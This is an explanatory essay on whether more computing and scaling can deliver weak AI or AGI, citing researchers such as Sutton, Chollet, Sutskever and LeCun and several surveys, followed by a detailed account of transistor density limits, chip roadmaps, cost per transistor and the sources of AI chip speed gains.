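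Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he drew a similar conclusion from 70 years of AI research. Sutton argues that researchers keep building their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This helps at first, but then progress levels off, and a more general method that can use far more computing overtakes these programs.

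In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat programs designed around human strategy. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods displaced programs built on hand-coded facts about words and the vocal tract. Sutton attributes the pattern to the falling cost of computing. He argues that researchers tend to plan as though computing power will stay fixed, which makes hand-coding knowledge look like the best way to improve a program, but far more computing power becomes available soon after a typical project ends. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem able to keep improving with any amount of computing power.

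All his examples come from fields where a general method had already won, so they cannot show how often such methods fail. The essay also compares methods only with one another, so it gives researchers good reason to prefer learning to hand-coded rules, but no estimate of how much computing either would need to reach a given ability.

The bolder claim, known as the scaling hypothesis, is that a simple, general network will keep gaining broader abilities if developers increase its size, data and training compute, without any fundamentally new idea. Its best-known statement is Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written after OpenAI's GPT-3 proved able to do tasks that nobody had specifically trained it to do. *Position* (2026), a paper that favours agent systems over ever larger single models, quotes a 2022 DeepMind paper as an example of the hypothesis. DeepMind's researchers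 wrote that scaling could produce an agent that handles many tasks and learns others from little extra data.

*Position* objects that each increase in scale now brings a smaller improvement. But scaling laws implied this from the start, so diminishing returns don't refute the hypothesis, though they do make it expensive to act on.

For weak AI, the hypothesis does not have to hold all the way to human ability. Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape being flooded by rising computing power, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computers achieve weak AI once they can do enough useful tasks, even if they never master the abilities on the peaks.

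### What a larger model might still lack

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that larger networks will become reliable. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he argued that scaling laws track how well a model predicts words, not how well it understands them. A network that is usually right may be good enough for labelling photographs but not for driving a car, where a rare mistake can kill someone. He wanted developers to combine networks with explicit symbols and rules, like those in algebra and ordinary programs.

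Models have since become much better at reasoning, which is evidence that progress did not hit a wall in 2022. It is less clear how strongly this supports scaling. *AGI, ASI, A*I*, a blog post from January 2026, lists reasoning models and tool use among the major advances that came after GPT-4, and only making GPT-4 larger might not have produced either.

François Chollet, the creator of the programming library Keras, thinks that the AI field confuses skill with intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that enough training data or built-in knowledge can give a system almost any level of skill at a fixed task, so high skill reveals little about how the system would handle an unfamiliar one. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and amount of practice. To measure this, he published ARC, a set of puzzles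 that each show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that connects the paired grids and apply it to a new grid.

In December 2024 Chollet reported that OpenAI's o3 model had solved 76% of a set of these puzzles, and 88% when it used about 170 times as much computing. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o had solved about 5%. More computing helped, but Chollet credited the jump to a new method and wrote that no amount of extra computing would have got GPT-4 the same result.

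Ilya Sutskever, who co-developed AlexNet and was later OpenAI's chief scientist, has a similar complaint about the scaling he helped bring about. In the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people. A model might score well on difficult tests, yet introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second. He described one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and has the better career. He thinks models resemble the first student, partly because companies design training tasks with the published tests in mind.

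Sutskever calls the years from about 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection. Companies liked this stage because more data and computing reliably gave a better model, which research cannot guarantee. But the supply of text is finite, and he does not believe 100 times the scale would transform everything. He expects a return to research, this time "just with big computers".

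Sutskever thinks that more computing can make up for the lack of one method, the value function. Reinforcement learning, as companies usually practise it, scores a model only at the end of a task, so the model may take thousands of steps before it learns anything. A value function estimates partway through whether things are going well, just as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever believes that a model without a value function can still do everything it could do with one, but more slowly. He does not say that computing can also make up for poor generalisation, which he considers the more fundamental problem.

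Sutskever benefits if ideas matter more than scale, because his company, Safe Superintelligence, competes with developers that own far more GPUs. His example of the alternating bugs is also a year old, and newer models can complete much longer programming tasks. His comparison with people is less dated. He notes that a fifteen-year-old has seen only a tiny fraction of the data used in pretraining, yet already avoids mistakes that models make.

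Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in early 2025 that making language models larger would not by itself lead to human-level AI, according to Fortune (2025). He thinks a machine needs a world model, which predicts what will happen next and what each possible action would change. He proposed in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that the machine learn much of this by watching the world. It would predict an abstract description of the next moment instead of every pixel, and plan by trying out actions inside the model.

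A report on the future of the field from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI (2025), argues in its chapter on robots that an agent cannot learn how to act by passively taking in text or video. Such an agent typically learns which things go together, whereas one that acts can test what causes what. The chapter also finds no intrinsic obstacle so far to machines that act in the world as capably as people.

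Sutton takes the most radical position of the five. In the interview *Richard Sutton*, two months before Sutskever's, he told Patel that language models learn what a person would say in a given situation, not what will happen as a result. He said they have no goal in the outside world, so they get no feedback on whether they said the right thing, whereas an animal tries things, sees what follows and keeps learning all its life.

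Patel pointed out that many people cite *The Bitter Lesson* to justify scaling language models. Sutton answered that these models use massive computing but also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of his lesson. Patel asked why a language model could not serve as the starting point for such systems. Sutton granted that it could in principle, but said that in practice researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it.

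Patel's best counterexample was mathematics. Language models trained further with reinforcement learning had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so they did seem to have a goal. Sutton replied that mathematics is about working out consequences, while facts about the physical world have to be learned from experience. Programming lies somewhere between the two, since an agent can run its code and see what happens. The same kind of training has worked well there too, so Sutton's boundary is harder to draw than he suggests.

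### What surveys of researchers add

AAAI surveyed its research community for the same report. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

The survey drew 475 people. Two thirds gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and only 31% answered those on robots, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people, and perhaps of those with the firmest opinions about AGI. The sample also has relatively few people from the companies that train the largest models, who know more about recent results but also have more to gain from believing that scaling will work.

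Fortune presented the result as support for LeCun. But "current AI approaches" is broader than language models. It could include reinforcement learning and the early world models that some laboratories already build. Respondents who took the phrase that way expressed more doubt than LeCun did.

Newer surveys have focused on other questions. O'Donovan and colleagues analysed 4,260 responses they collected from AI researchers in the summer of 2024, but focused on risks, benefits and worries. In 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 foreign-policy experts, as Brandt and Segal describe in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*. The experts split almost evenly on whether only a few actors would be able to develop the most advanced AI in 2035 (46%) or dozens would (54%). Brandt and Segal suspect that the split reflects a disagreement about scaling, with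 one group expecting scaling laws to hold and the other expecting breakthroughs that make AI cheaper. This is their interpretation, as the question did not ask about scaling, and most of the respondents do not work on AI models.

Researchers can doubt that scaling is enough and still expect AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, cites a large survey that asked AI researchers when machines will outperform people at every task. The median answer was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous survey. Different people answered AAAI's questions, but the two results are compatible if researchers expect someone to find better methods within a few decades.

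Researchers have a poor record of predicting which methods will advance AI. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013, around when AlexNet appeared. It asked experts which approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, and they could select several. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%, ahead of neural networks with 39.6% and faster hardware with 37.3%, while 32.5% selected methods that were still unknown. A majority's doubts about today's approaches are therefore some evidence against them, but weaker evidence than in a field with a better record of prediction.

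### Computing and the search for new methods

Even if all these objections are right, believers in hardware still expect someone to find the missing methods, and they expect more computing to speed up the search. In his exchange with Hanson, Moravec argued that evolution had produced natural intelligence in at most about 10¹⁸ survival experiments, including all the failures. He argued that engineers had already repeated much of that work, so a feasible amount of trial and error should finish it.

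He then made a simple model of the search. He assumed that human-level AI needs 10¹⁴ instructions per second, that an ordinary research computer starts at 10⁸ and that the cost of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with ordinary computers would have enough power in year 20. If the funders kept only ten researchers and gave each a machine a hundred times as powerful, those ten would have enough power in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then, because many discoveries depend on luck and a larger group has more chances to be lucky.

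Hanson objected that the model left out the most important quantities, which are how many trials the search needs and how the number of trials depends on researchers and machines. Nobody has supplied them since. Without them, the argument from evolution can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive, and anyone can always explain its absence by assuming that the search needs still more trials.

The best evidence that computing power helps comes from ideas that had to wait for it, such as backpropagation and convolutional networks. Yet the decisive experiments often used modest hardware. AlexNet's developers used two GPUs. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reports training on one machine with eight GPUs. Cheap, widely available computing seems to have mattered more for these discoveries than the largest cluster of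 the day.

Later discoveries may require larger experiments. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats scaling and new methods as separate routes to more capable AI, but raises the possibility that researchers will recognise a better method only after trying it at sufficient scale. Reaching that scale would take a lot of extra work and investment to adapt hardware and software that developers may have built around the old method. The paper calls forecasts beyond such a change "quite vacuous", because nobody can say how much energy, computing or data an unknown method will need.

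Developers are dividing their effort between the two routes. *AGI, ASI, A*I* quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that the lab puts about half of its effort into scaling and the other half into new ideas.

AI systems that do research would change Moravec's model. Hanson remarked that if adding workers never became less efficient, the best plan would be to stop research until hardware was cheap enough, then hire millions of researchers. He was commenting on the model, but developers can run many copies of an AI researcher on the same GPUs that run its experiments. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who expect AGI to take a long time should reconsider if AI systems automate more than half of AI research. Even then, experiments take time, and a thousand copies of one model may produce less varied ideas than a thousand people.

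### Why the claims are compatible

Weak AI is a much lower standard than AGI, so a person can believe both that current hardware and methods are enough for weak AI and that those methods would not reach AGI with any amount of hardware.

Sutskever and Sutton both come close to this position. In the interview where he doubted the value of another hundredfold increase in scale, Sutskever also told Patel that AI will spread through the economy and that people will feel its impact very strongly. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, which is low for a candidate AGI but considerable for weak AI.

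John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser, held an older version of the combination, with even more confidence in hardware. Moravec recalls that in the early 1970s McCarthy wrote in many essays that existing computers were already fast enough for human-level intelligence. McCarthy thought the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, and joked that these would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. He was probably wrong about the computers, which could not even process stereo images in real time. But his position was coherent, and his claim that the hardware is fast enough becomes more plausible as computers improve.

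The two claims conflict only if the first is extended to all human abilities. Moravec extends it this way. He compares growing computer power to a flood that covers chess and theorem proving and eventually everything else, which makes weak AI an early stage of AGI. Chollet, LeCun and Sutton deny that more hardware can get that far without a different kind of method.

### Three meanings of "enough"

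Much of the remaining disagreement comes from different meanings of "enough". Someone who says that hardware is enough may mean that developers can reach AGI by running today's method at a larger scale. This is the scaling hypothesis, and AAAI's respondents were judging a very similar claim. The hypothesis requires that returns to scale continue, that data does not run out, and that the method lacks no essential ability. Marcus, Chollet, LeCun, Sutskever and Sutton all dispute the last condition.

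Hardware can also be enough in the sense that the necessary ideas already exist, perhaps scattered over several fields, and only a machine that can run them is missing. This was largely true of image recognition before AlexNet, although the network also needed a large collection of labelled photographs. Dan Clemmensen, an engineer who took part in the exchange with Hanson, thought in 1998 that reprogrammable chips might already provide the hardware for human-level AI, leaving "merely" a small matter of programming, which has taken decades so far. Sutton may be nearer to this view than his criticism of language models suggests. He rejects the method that most companies scale, but he does not say that the right one is unknown, and he told Patel that agents which learn from experience already exist.

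The second claim is that enough hardware makes the discovery of new methods likely. A researcher who holds it can accept every criticism of today's models and still expect more computing to lead to AGI, because it lets researchers run the experiments that find something better. Moravec's argument from evolution depends only on this claim. *The Bitter Lesson* is also consistent with it, since in each of Sutton's examples someone still had to find a way to use the computing.

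The brain comparison estimates how fast a computer would have to be if it had a program as good as the brain's, which does not by itself establish any of the three. To derive a date for AGI from it, a forecaster must also assume either that the program already exists in pieces or that people will find it soon after the hardware arrives. The claim about weak AI requires much less, only that today's methods work well enough on a useful set of tasks at a size developers can afford.

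The meanings also call for different kinds of hardware growth. If AGI requires the same method on a larger scale, progress depends on the size of the largest single training run, so a limit on how many GPUs can work together would be a serious obstacle. If it requires discoveries, progress depends on how many experiments researchers can run, and many separate clusters of cheap GPUs would work nearly as well as one large machine.

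## How much denser transistors can still become

Packing transistors more tightly lets each chip do more, whether AI needs one huge cluster or many small ones. Manufacturers still raise transistor density with every process node, but the latest gains are small and come more from changing how the transistor is built than from shrinking it in every direction.

### Why shrinking became difficult

Current enters a transistor at the source, crosses a strip of silicon called the channel and leaves at the drain. An electrode called the gate controls whether the channel conducts. In the planar transistor, the standard design until the 2010s, the gate lies flat on top of the channel. *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack* (2026), from the newsletter More Than Moore, explains that shrinking a planar transistor too far brings its source and drain so close that electrons leak between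 them.

Engineers measure the gate's control by the change in voltage needed to change the current tenfold. At room temperature a conventional transistor needs at least 60 millivolts, and planar ones typically need 80 to 100. If a transistor's off state is 300 millivolts below the point where it switches on, turning it off cuts the current 100,000-fold at 60 millivolts per factor of ten but only 1,000-fold at 100 millivolts, so a hundred times as much current leaks through.

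Lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light, sets another limit. The narrowest line that a machine can print is roughly

line width ≈ 0.32 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The most advanced machines, made by the Dutch company ASML, use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. According to Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026), the standard machines have an aperture of 0.33 and resolve 13 nm, while a newer type reaches 0.55 and resolves 8 nm. A possible later type with an aperture of 0.75 would resolve about 6 nm by the same formula. Manufacturers can print finer patterns than a machine resolves by exposing one layer several times, but every extra exposure adds cost and a chance of misalignment.

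The copper wires that connect transistors conduct less well as they get thinner. Each needs a lining to keep the copper in place, and the lining has not thinned as fast as the wire. *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* (Martins and Kobylinska) describes a recent lining slightly under 2 nm thick. A 2 nm lining on each side takes up a fifth of the width of a 20 nm wire and two fifths of the width of a 10 nm wire. Electrons also scatter more often from the surfaces of a thin wire, so its resistance rises faster than its size alone would suggest. Signals then spend more of their time in the wiring, so faster transistors speed up the chip less.

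Packing wires closer together also limits how much power a smaller circuit saves. In the online discussion *Declining density scaling trend for TSMC nodes*, which Chen started, an engineer compared real circuit layouts at 5 nm and 3 nm and found that similar cells used almost as much power at 3 nm. The wires were shorter, but each micrometre of wire took more charge to switch because the neighbouring wires were closer.

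Smaller transistors also vary more from one another. The silicon sheets in the newest designs are about 5 nm thick, which More Than Moore puts at 15 atoms, so adding or removing one layer of atoms changes the thickness by about 7%. Mechanical stress varies with a transistor's position on the chip and affects how much current the transistor carries. Designers have to choose voltages and timings at which the slowest transistors still work, which wastes some of the faster ones' performance.

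### Changing the transistor's shape

Designers build a processor from standard cells, ready-made blocks of a few transistors. Each cell performs a simple logical operation. The cells sit in rows of fixed height, and their width depends on the gate pitch, the distance from one transistor gate to the next. A manufacturer can therefore raise density by reducing either the gate pitch or the cell height.

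The FinFET, which replaced the planar transistor in advanced chips, has a channel turned on its side to form a thin fin, with the gate covering three of its faces. This shape gives the gate better control of the current, so the channel can be shorter. A transistor may have several fins, and manufacturers have made cells shorter by removing some of them. The densest cells of TSMC's 7 nm node had two fins per transistor, while one 3 nm version alternates rows of two-fin and one-fin cells. Removing a fin also reduces the current the transistor can carry, and every transistor needs at least one fin.

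In a gate-all-around transistor, the channel is a stack of horizontal nanosheets, each with the gate on all four sides. Designers can vary the width of the sheets to trade speed against power, whereas with fins they can only change the number. Samsung introduced the design in 2022. TSMC followed with its 2 nm node, N2, which entered volume production at the end of 2025 (Jacobs, *TSMC's 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production*).

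The next candidate is the complementary FET, or CFET. Logic circuits pair two types of transistor, n-type and p-type, one of which conducts when the other blocks. Existing chips place them side by side, while a CFET stacks one on top of the other. Ideally this doubles the density, but the stacked transistors still need room for wires. Always Be Curious cites Intel experiments in which logic circuits shrank by 30 to 50%.

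The two main ways to build a CFET are the monolithic method, which forms both layers in a single sequence of steps, and the sequential method, which makes them separately and joins them by wafer bonding. In *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies*, the Belgian research institute imec considers the monolithic method the faster path to production for now, because flipping and bonding wafers distorts them and makes the layers hard to align. imec's latest monolithic test devices are still far from a product. An improved contact raised the share of working p-type transistors in the bottom layer from 45% to 85%, but a processor with billions of transistors needs almost all of them to work.

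Moving the power wiring to the back of the chip, called backside power delivery, also saves space. Power normally enters from the front and passes through 15 or more layers of metal, where its wiring takes up room that signal wires could use. Backside power delivery frees that room and makes shorter cells practical, as SemiAnalysis' *Clash of the Foundries* explains. Intel already uses it in its 18A node. TSMC plans to introduce it with its A16 node at the end of 2026 and expects chips to become 7 to 10% denser, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm class chips*.

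It also makes cooling harder, because the manufacturer has to grind the wafer so thin that the silicon no longer spreads heat well. Martins and Kobylinska cite simulations by imec in which parts of a processor became up to 14°C hotter.

### Density from 7 nm to 2 nm

Since node names no longer measure anything, Intel proposed that every manufacturer publish a density based on two common cells. TelecomTV's *Let's clear up the node naming mess* gives the formula:

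density = 0.6 × (transistors in a NAND cell ÷ its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in a scan flip-flop ÷ its area)

A NAND cell is a small logic cell with four transistors, and a scan flip-flop is a larger cell that stores a bit. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* gives the NAND cell a width of 3 gate pitches, and the scan flip-flop a width of 19 gate pitches and 32 transistors. With these values, the formula reduces to about 1.47 ÷ (cell height × gate pitch).

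Angstronomics measured these two dimensions in microscope images of an Apple processor built on TSMC's 5 nm node, N5. A cell height of 210 nm and a gate pitch of 51 nm give a density of 138 million transistors per square millimetre. The industry had assumed about 171 million, because TSMC had said that N5 was 1.8 times as dense as its 7 nm node. By the formula, it is 1.52 times as dense. TSMC's figure came from comparing layouts of one processor core, which a designer can make larger or smaller by trading area against speed.

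The table gives results for the densest widely reported cells at each TSMC node. The 3 nm and 2 nm dimensions come from an online discussion, Nenni's *2nm Leaked Logic Density Comparison from X (Rapidus TSMC, Intel Samsung)*, so they are less certain than the 5 nm measurements.

| Node | Volume production | Cell height × gate pitch (nm) | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| N7 (7 nm) | 2018 | 240 × 57 | 91 |
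| N5 (5 nm) | 2020 | 210 × 51 | 138 |
| N3E (3 nm) | 2023 | 143 × 48 | 215 |
| N2 (2 nm) | 2025 | 130 × 48 | 236 |

More Than Moore lists 108 million transistors per square millimetre for N7. This is higher than Angstronomics' figure because it leaves out the gaps between cells, which Angstronomics includes. At 7 nm, each cell needed an extra gate pitch of space.

Density rose 2.6-fold in seven years, doubling about every five years. Shorter cells contributed a factor of 1.85, while smaller gate pitch and narrower gaps contributed about 1.2 each. The last step, from N3E to N2, added only 10%.

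AI chips tend to be less dense than these figures because they use larger, faster cells. Angstronomics calculates 92 million transistors per square millimeter for the high-performance cells at 5 nm, which is close to the average density of Nvidia's H100.

Published densities for N2 differ by a third. TrendForce's *Rapidus 2HP Reportedly Surpasses Intel 18A Logic Density* (2025) reports 236 million transistors per square millimeter, exactly what the formula gives for the dimensions in the table. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared* gives the analysis firm TechInsights' estimate of 313 million. Both figures exclude memory and high-performance cells, so the difference must come from which high-density logic cell each assumes.

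The analyst Scotten Jones explains in *IEDM 2025* (Jones, 2025) that TechInsights had measured N3E and scaled the result by TSMC's claimed improvement, because TSMC had not published N2's dimensions. A participant in Nenni's discussion suspects the starting point was a 3 nm cell with only one fin per transistor. The numbers fit this guess. Rows of two-fin cells are 169 nm tall, and rows that alternate between one-fin and two-fin cells average 143 nm, so a one-fin row should be about 117 nm tall. That gives 262 million transistors per square millimetre at 3 nm. Adding the 15 to 20% TSMC claims for N2 gives 302 to 315 million.

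If so, 313 million is for the densest cell the process might allow, and 236 million is for a cell designers are more likely to use. Angstronomics expects one-fin cells to have limited use because their transistors would be weak and their wiring too crowded. The 236 million figure is the one to compare with the 215 million in the table.

Finished chips have improved more slowly than cells. The densest have gained about 35% in about five years, which implies a doubling time of

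5 × ln 2 ÷ ln 1.35 ≈ 11.5 years

The first chip in that period was denser than the trend of its time, which makes later progress look slower. If it had been 10% less dense, density would have risen 50%, with a doubling time of about eight and a half years. That is still less than a quarter as fast as under Moore's law.

### The memory that stopped shrinking

The formula leaves out SRAM, which takes up much of a modern processor. An SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors. Comptoir du Hardware's *TSMC A14* (2026) gives the cell's area as about 0.021 square micrometres at 5 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm, down from 0.027 at 7 nm. TSMC's first 3 nm version had a cell about 5% smaller, but the company went back to the larger cell in the next version, N3E.

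At 2 nm, TSMC nevertheless fitted about 10% more memory into the same area. *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* (LaPedus, 2025) reports a density of 38.1 megabits per square millimetre. The cell was still 0.021 square micrometres, so the gain came from the circuits around the cells. Gate-all-around transistors leak less when off, which allowed TSMC to connect 512 cells to one shared wire instead of 256, so that more cells shared the same reading and writing circuits.

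Multiplying the density by the cell area shows that cells fill about 80% of the memory at 2 nm, compared with 68% at 7 nm, so filling more of the memory with cells can raise density by at most another quarter. An earlier Tom's Hardware report, *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*, gave the 2 nm cell an area of only 0.0175 square micrometres. With that area, cells would fill 67% of the memory, almost the same as at 7 nm. That area may have been calculated by assuming that the share had not changed.

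When TSMC quotes the density of a whole chip, it assumes the chip is 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue circuits. If the logic became twice as dense and nothing else shrank, the chip would still need 75% of its old area, so its overall density would rise by only a third.

TSMC expects the cell to shrink to less than 0.017 square micrometres in its next full node, A14. That would make it about 19% smaller, after almost no shrinkage over three nodes.

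### What manufacturers and laboratories plan

*TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that A14 should reach mass production in the second half of 2028, with logic 23% denser than in an improved version of N2. A follow-up called A13, due a year later, should reduce chip area by about 6%. TSMC's claims for 5 nm turned out too high by the standard formula, so these may be too high as well.

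Much of the industry follows imec's roadmap for the longer term. An imec article from September 2026 gives the order of the nodes without dates. On this roadmap, gate-all-around transistors last until A10. At A7, manufacturers can keep using them, switch to CFETs, or divide the chip into stacked layers made with different processes. CFETs then extend the roadmap to at least A3.

The dates come from press accounts of imec's presentations. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (2026) gives earlier dates for the last nodes than Mujtaba's *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034*.

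| Node | Tom's Hardware | Mujtaba | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A14 | 2028 | 2028 | 45 | 115 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 2031 | 42 | 98 |
| A7 | 2033 | 2034 | 42 | 80 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 2036–37 | 42 | 64 |
| A3 | 2038 | 2040 | 39 | 50 |

Mujtaba adds that the years mark the end of development, so mass production could start later. But the disagreement over dates changes the outlook little. imec's 2 nm generation has a gate pitch of 48 nm and a cell height of 132 nm, and the product of the two falls 3.25-fold by A3. Density therefore doubles about every seven years if A3 arrives in 2038, or about every nine if it arrives in 2040. Nearly all of the improvement comes from shorter cells, since the gate pitch stays at 42 nm for three nodes in a row.

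IBM announced a more ambitious design in June 2026, a 0.7 nm prototype called NanoStack. It is a sequential CFET in which the upper transistors are offset from the lower ones, so wires can reach both directly. IBM also gives each layer the crystal orientation that suits its type of transistor.

Building the upper layer without damaging the lower one is difficult because normal manufacturing steps need high temperatures. With conventional methods, the transistors leaked about a hundred times as much current and needed 0.55 volts to switch on instead of 0.35. IBM says a different way of making the gates almost eliminated the problem.

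IBM announced 100 billion transistors on an area the size of a fingernail, which works out at 666 million per square millimetre. More Than Moore applied the standard formula and got between about 382 million and 548 million, depending on the dimensions assumed. The same formula gives at most 273 million for IBM's 2 nm prototype of 2021, a density no manufacturer has reached in production.

IBM expects NanoStack to take about five years to reach the market, and it needs a manufacturing partner. NanoStack's most favourable dimensions, a cell height of 64 nm and a gate pitch of 42 nm, match those of the A5 node on imec's roadmap. On IBM's schedule, the industry would have to reach them around 2031, at least four years earlier than imec expects.

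Another roadmap, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), which experts from across the industry compile, has already slipped. The five-year delay that Veedrac noted moved its target for a half-pitch of 8 nm to 2033. Half-pitch is half the distance from the centre of one line in a repeating pattern to the centre of the next. ASML's newer machines can already print at 8 nm, so the delay reflects more than the limits of lithography. The later date roughly agrees with Mujtaba's account of imec's plans, in which wires reach a spacing of 16 to 18 nm in 2034.

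### Cost per transistor

These plans would not necessarily make transistors cheaper. If we ignore defective chips, a transistor's price is the price of a wafer divided by the number of transistors on it. Google's Milind Shah found that this price stopped falling at 28 nm, and the figures for 2 nm suggest that it could now rise.

At the densities in the first table, a standard wafer of about 70,700 square millimetres holds about 15.2 trillion transistors at 3 nm and 16.7 trillion at 2 nm. A 2 nm wafer costs $30,000, according to press reports. If a 3 nm wafer costs $20,000, the price of a billion transistors rises 36%, from $1.32 at 3 nm to $1.80 at 2 nm. At that 3 nm price, a 2 nm wafer would have to cost less than about $22,000 for its transistors to be cheaper.

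Jones disputes the $30,000 figure. He says TechInsights estimates a lower price, and large customers pay much less than small ones. Before 3 nm production began, some customers insisted that wafers would cost $20,000 to $25,000, while TechInsights predicted less than $20,000. TechInsights concluded from TSMC's later accounts that its prediction had been right. But a lower price at 3 nm also lowers the price that 2 nm has to beat.

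Estimates of cost per transistor for older nodes depend on which density the analyst used. At 5 nm, the assumed density was 171 million transistors per square millimetre but the measured density was 138 million, so an estimate based on the assumed figure would be about a fifth too low. The date of the comparison also matters, because a factory's costs fall once the owner has paid off the equipment, which makes a new node look especially expensive next to an old one. These problems could change the size of any rise or fall at a given node, but they are unlikely to hide a return to the old pattern, in which each generation made transistors much cheaper.

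A new node may still benefit buyers of AI chips even if it does not lower this cost. TSMC says N2 uses 25 to 30% less power than N3E at the same speed, which matters to a company that is short of electricity. Better chip design can also get more computing from each transistor.

### Limits on silicon and limits on computation

The imec roadmap flattens because a silicon transistor's gate pitch has to leave room for the gate, the electrical contacts and the insulation between them, and none of these can shrink much further without more leakage or resistance. One way to shorten the gate is to replace the silicon channel with a material only a few atoms thick, such as molybdenum disulphide. Always Be Curious places such transistors around 2041 on imec's roadmap, and Mujtaba places them in 2043.

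Stacking avoids the limit on area, since a chip can in principle have more than two layers of transistors, which IBM says its offset design allows. But each added layer produces more heat that has to escape through the same surface. Unless each transistor uses less energy, cooling will limit the number of layers that can run at full speed.

Lowering the voltage would reduce that energy, but a transistor at room temperature needs at least 60 millivolts to change its current tenfold, which limits how far the voltage can fall. This minimum comes from the random thermal motion of electrons, so a better shape can bring a transistor closer to it but never below it. IBM's prototype already achieves 68 to 70 millivolts. Switches that are very cold or work on a different principle could go below 60.

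The limits on computation itself are much further away. According to an *MIT Technology Review* analysis summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), current computing speed is about 35 orders of magnitude below its theoretical maximum. The physicist Seth Lloyd derived that maximum by imagining a one-kilogram laptop that used its entire mass as energy for computing. It would perform about 10⁵⁰ operations per second, but its contents would be a plasma at hundreds of millions of degrees, so the calculation is little help in predicting what engineers can build.

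Energy use is closer to its limit. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

kT ln 2 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

of heat at room temperature, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. According to the analysis, today's chips use less than a million times this minimum. A factor of a million is about 20 doublings, so if energy efficiency doubled every two years, chips would reach the minimum within 40 years. Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. Reversible logic, which keeps enough information to run every step backward, could in principle use less energy, and researchers are working on it.

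## Why AI chips improved faster than their transistors

At its recent pace, transistor density quadruples in a decade. In the decade to 2023, a single Nvidia chip's peak speed at running neural networks rose about a thousandfold. Most of the difference came from chip design, and designers cannot repeat all of those gains.

### The factors behind a thousandfold gain

Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, divided the increase into four factors:

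| Source of gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16 |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process, from 28 nm to 5 nm | 2.5 |
| Sparsity (skipping zeros) | 2 |

The factors multiply to 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, the manufacturing process supplied about 13% of the gain.

The comparison starts with a 2012 chip that performed 3.94 trillion 32-bit operations per second and ends with the H100, at 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations with sparsity. An 8-bit operation does less than a 32-bit one. A stricter comparison leaves out sparsity and multiplies each speed by the number of bits:

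(2,000 × 8) ÷ (3.94 × 32) ≈ 127

By that measure, the chip still improved by about 60% a year.

Dally's division is also somewhat artificial. The circuits that execute the more powerful instructions use many transistors, and newer manufacturing processes made room for them. His factor of 2.5 therefore probably understates what denser transistors contributed.

### Shorter numbers

A multiplier circuit combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so halving the length of both shrinks the circuit to roughly a quarter of its size. Dally's figures for an old 45 nm process roughly fit this rule: a 32-bit multiplier occupies 7,700 square micrometres, a 16-bit one 1,640 and an 8-bit one 282. By the same rule, going from 32 bits to 8, a quarter of the length, could shrink the circuit by a factor of 16.

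The need for accuracy limits how few bits a chip can use for each number. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, uses one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction. Each block of 16 numbers shares a scale factor, which fits the few available values to the block's range.

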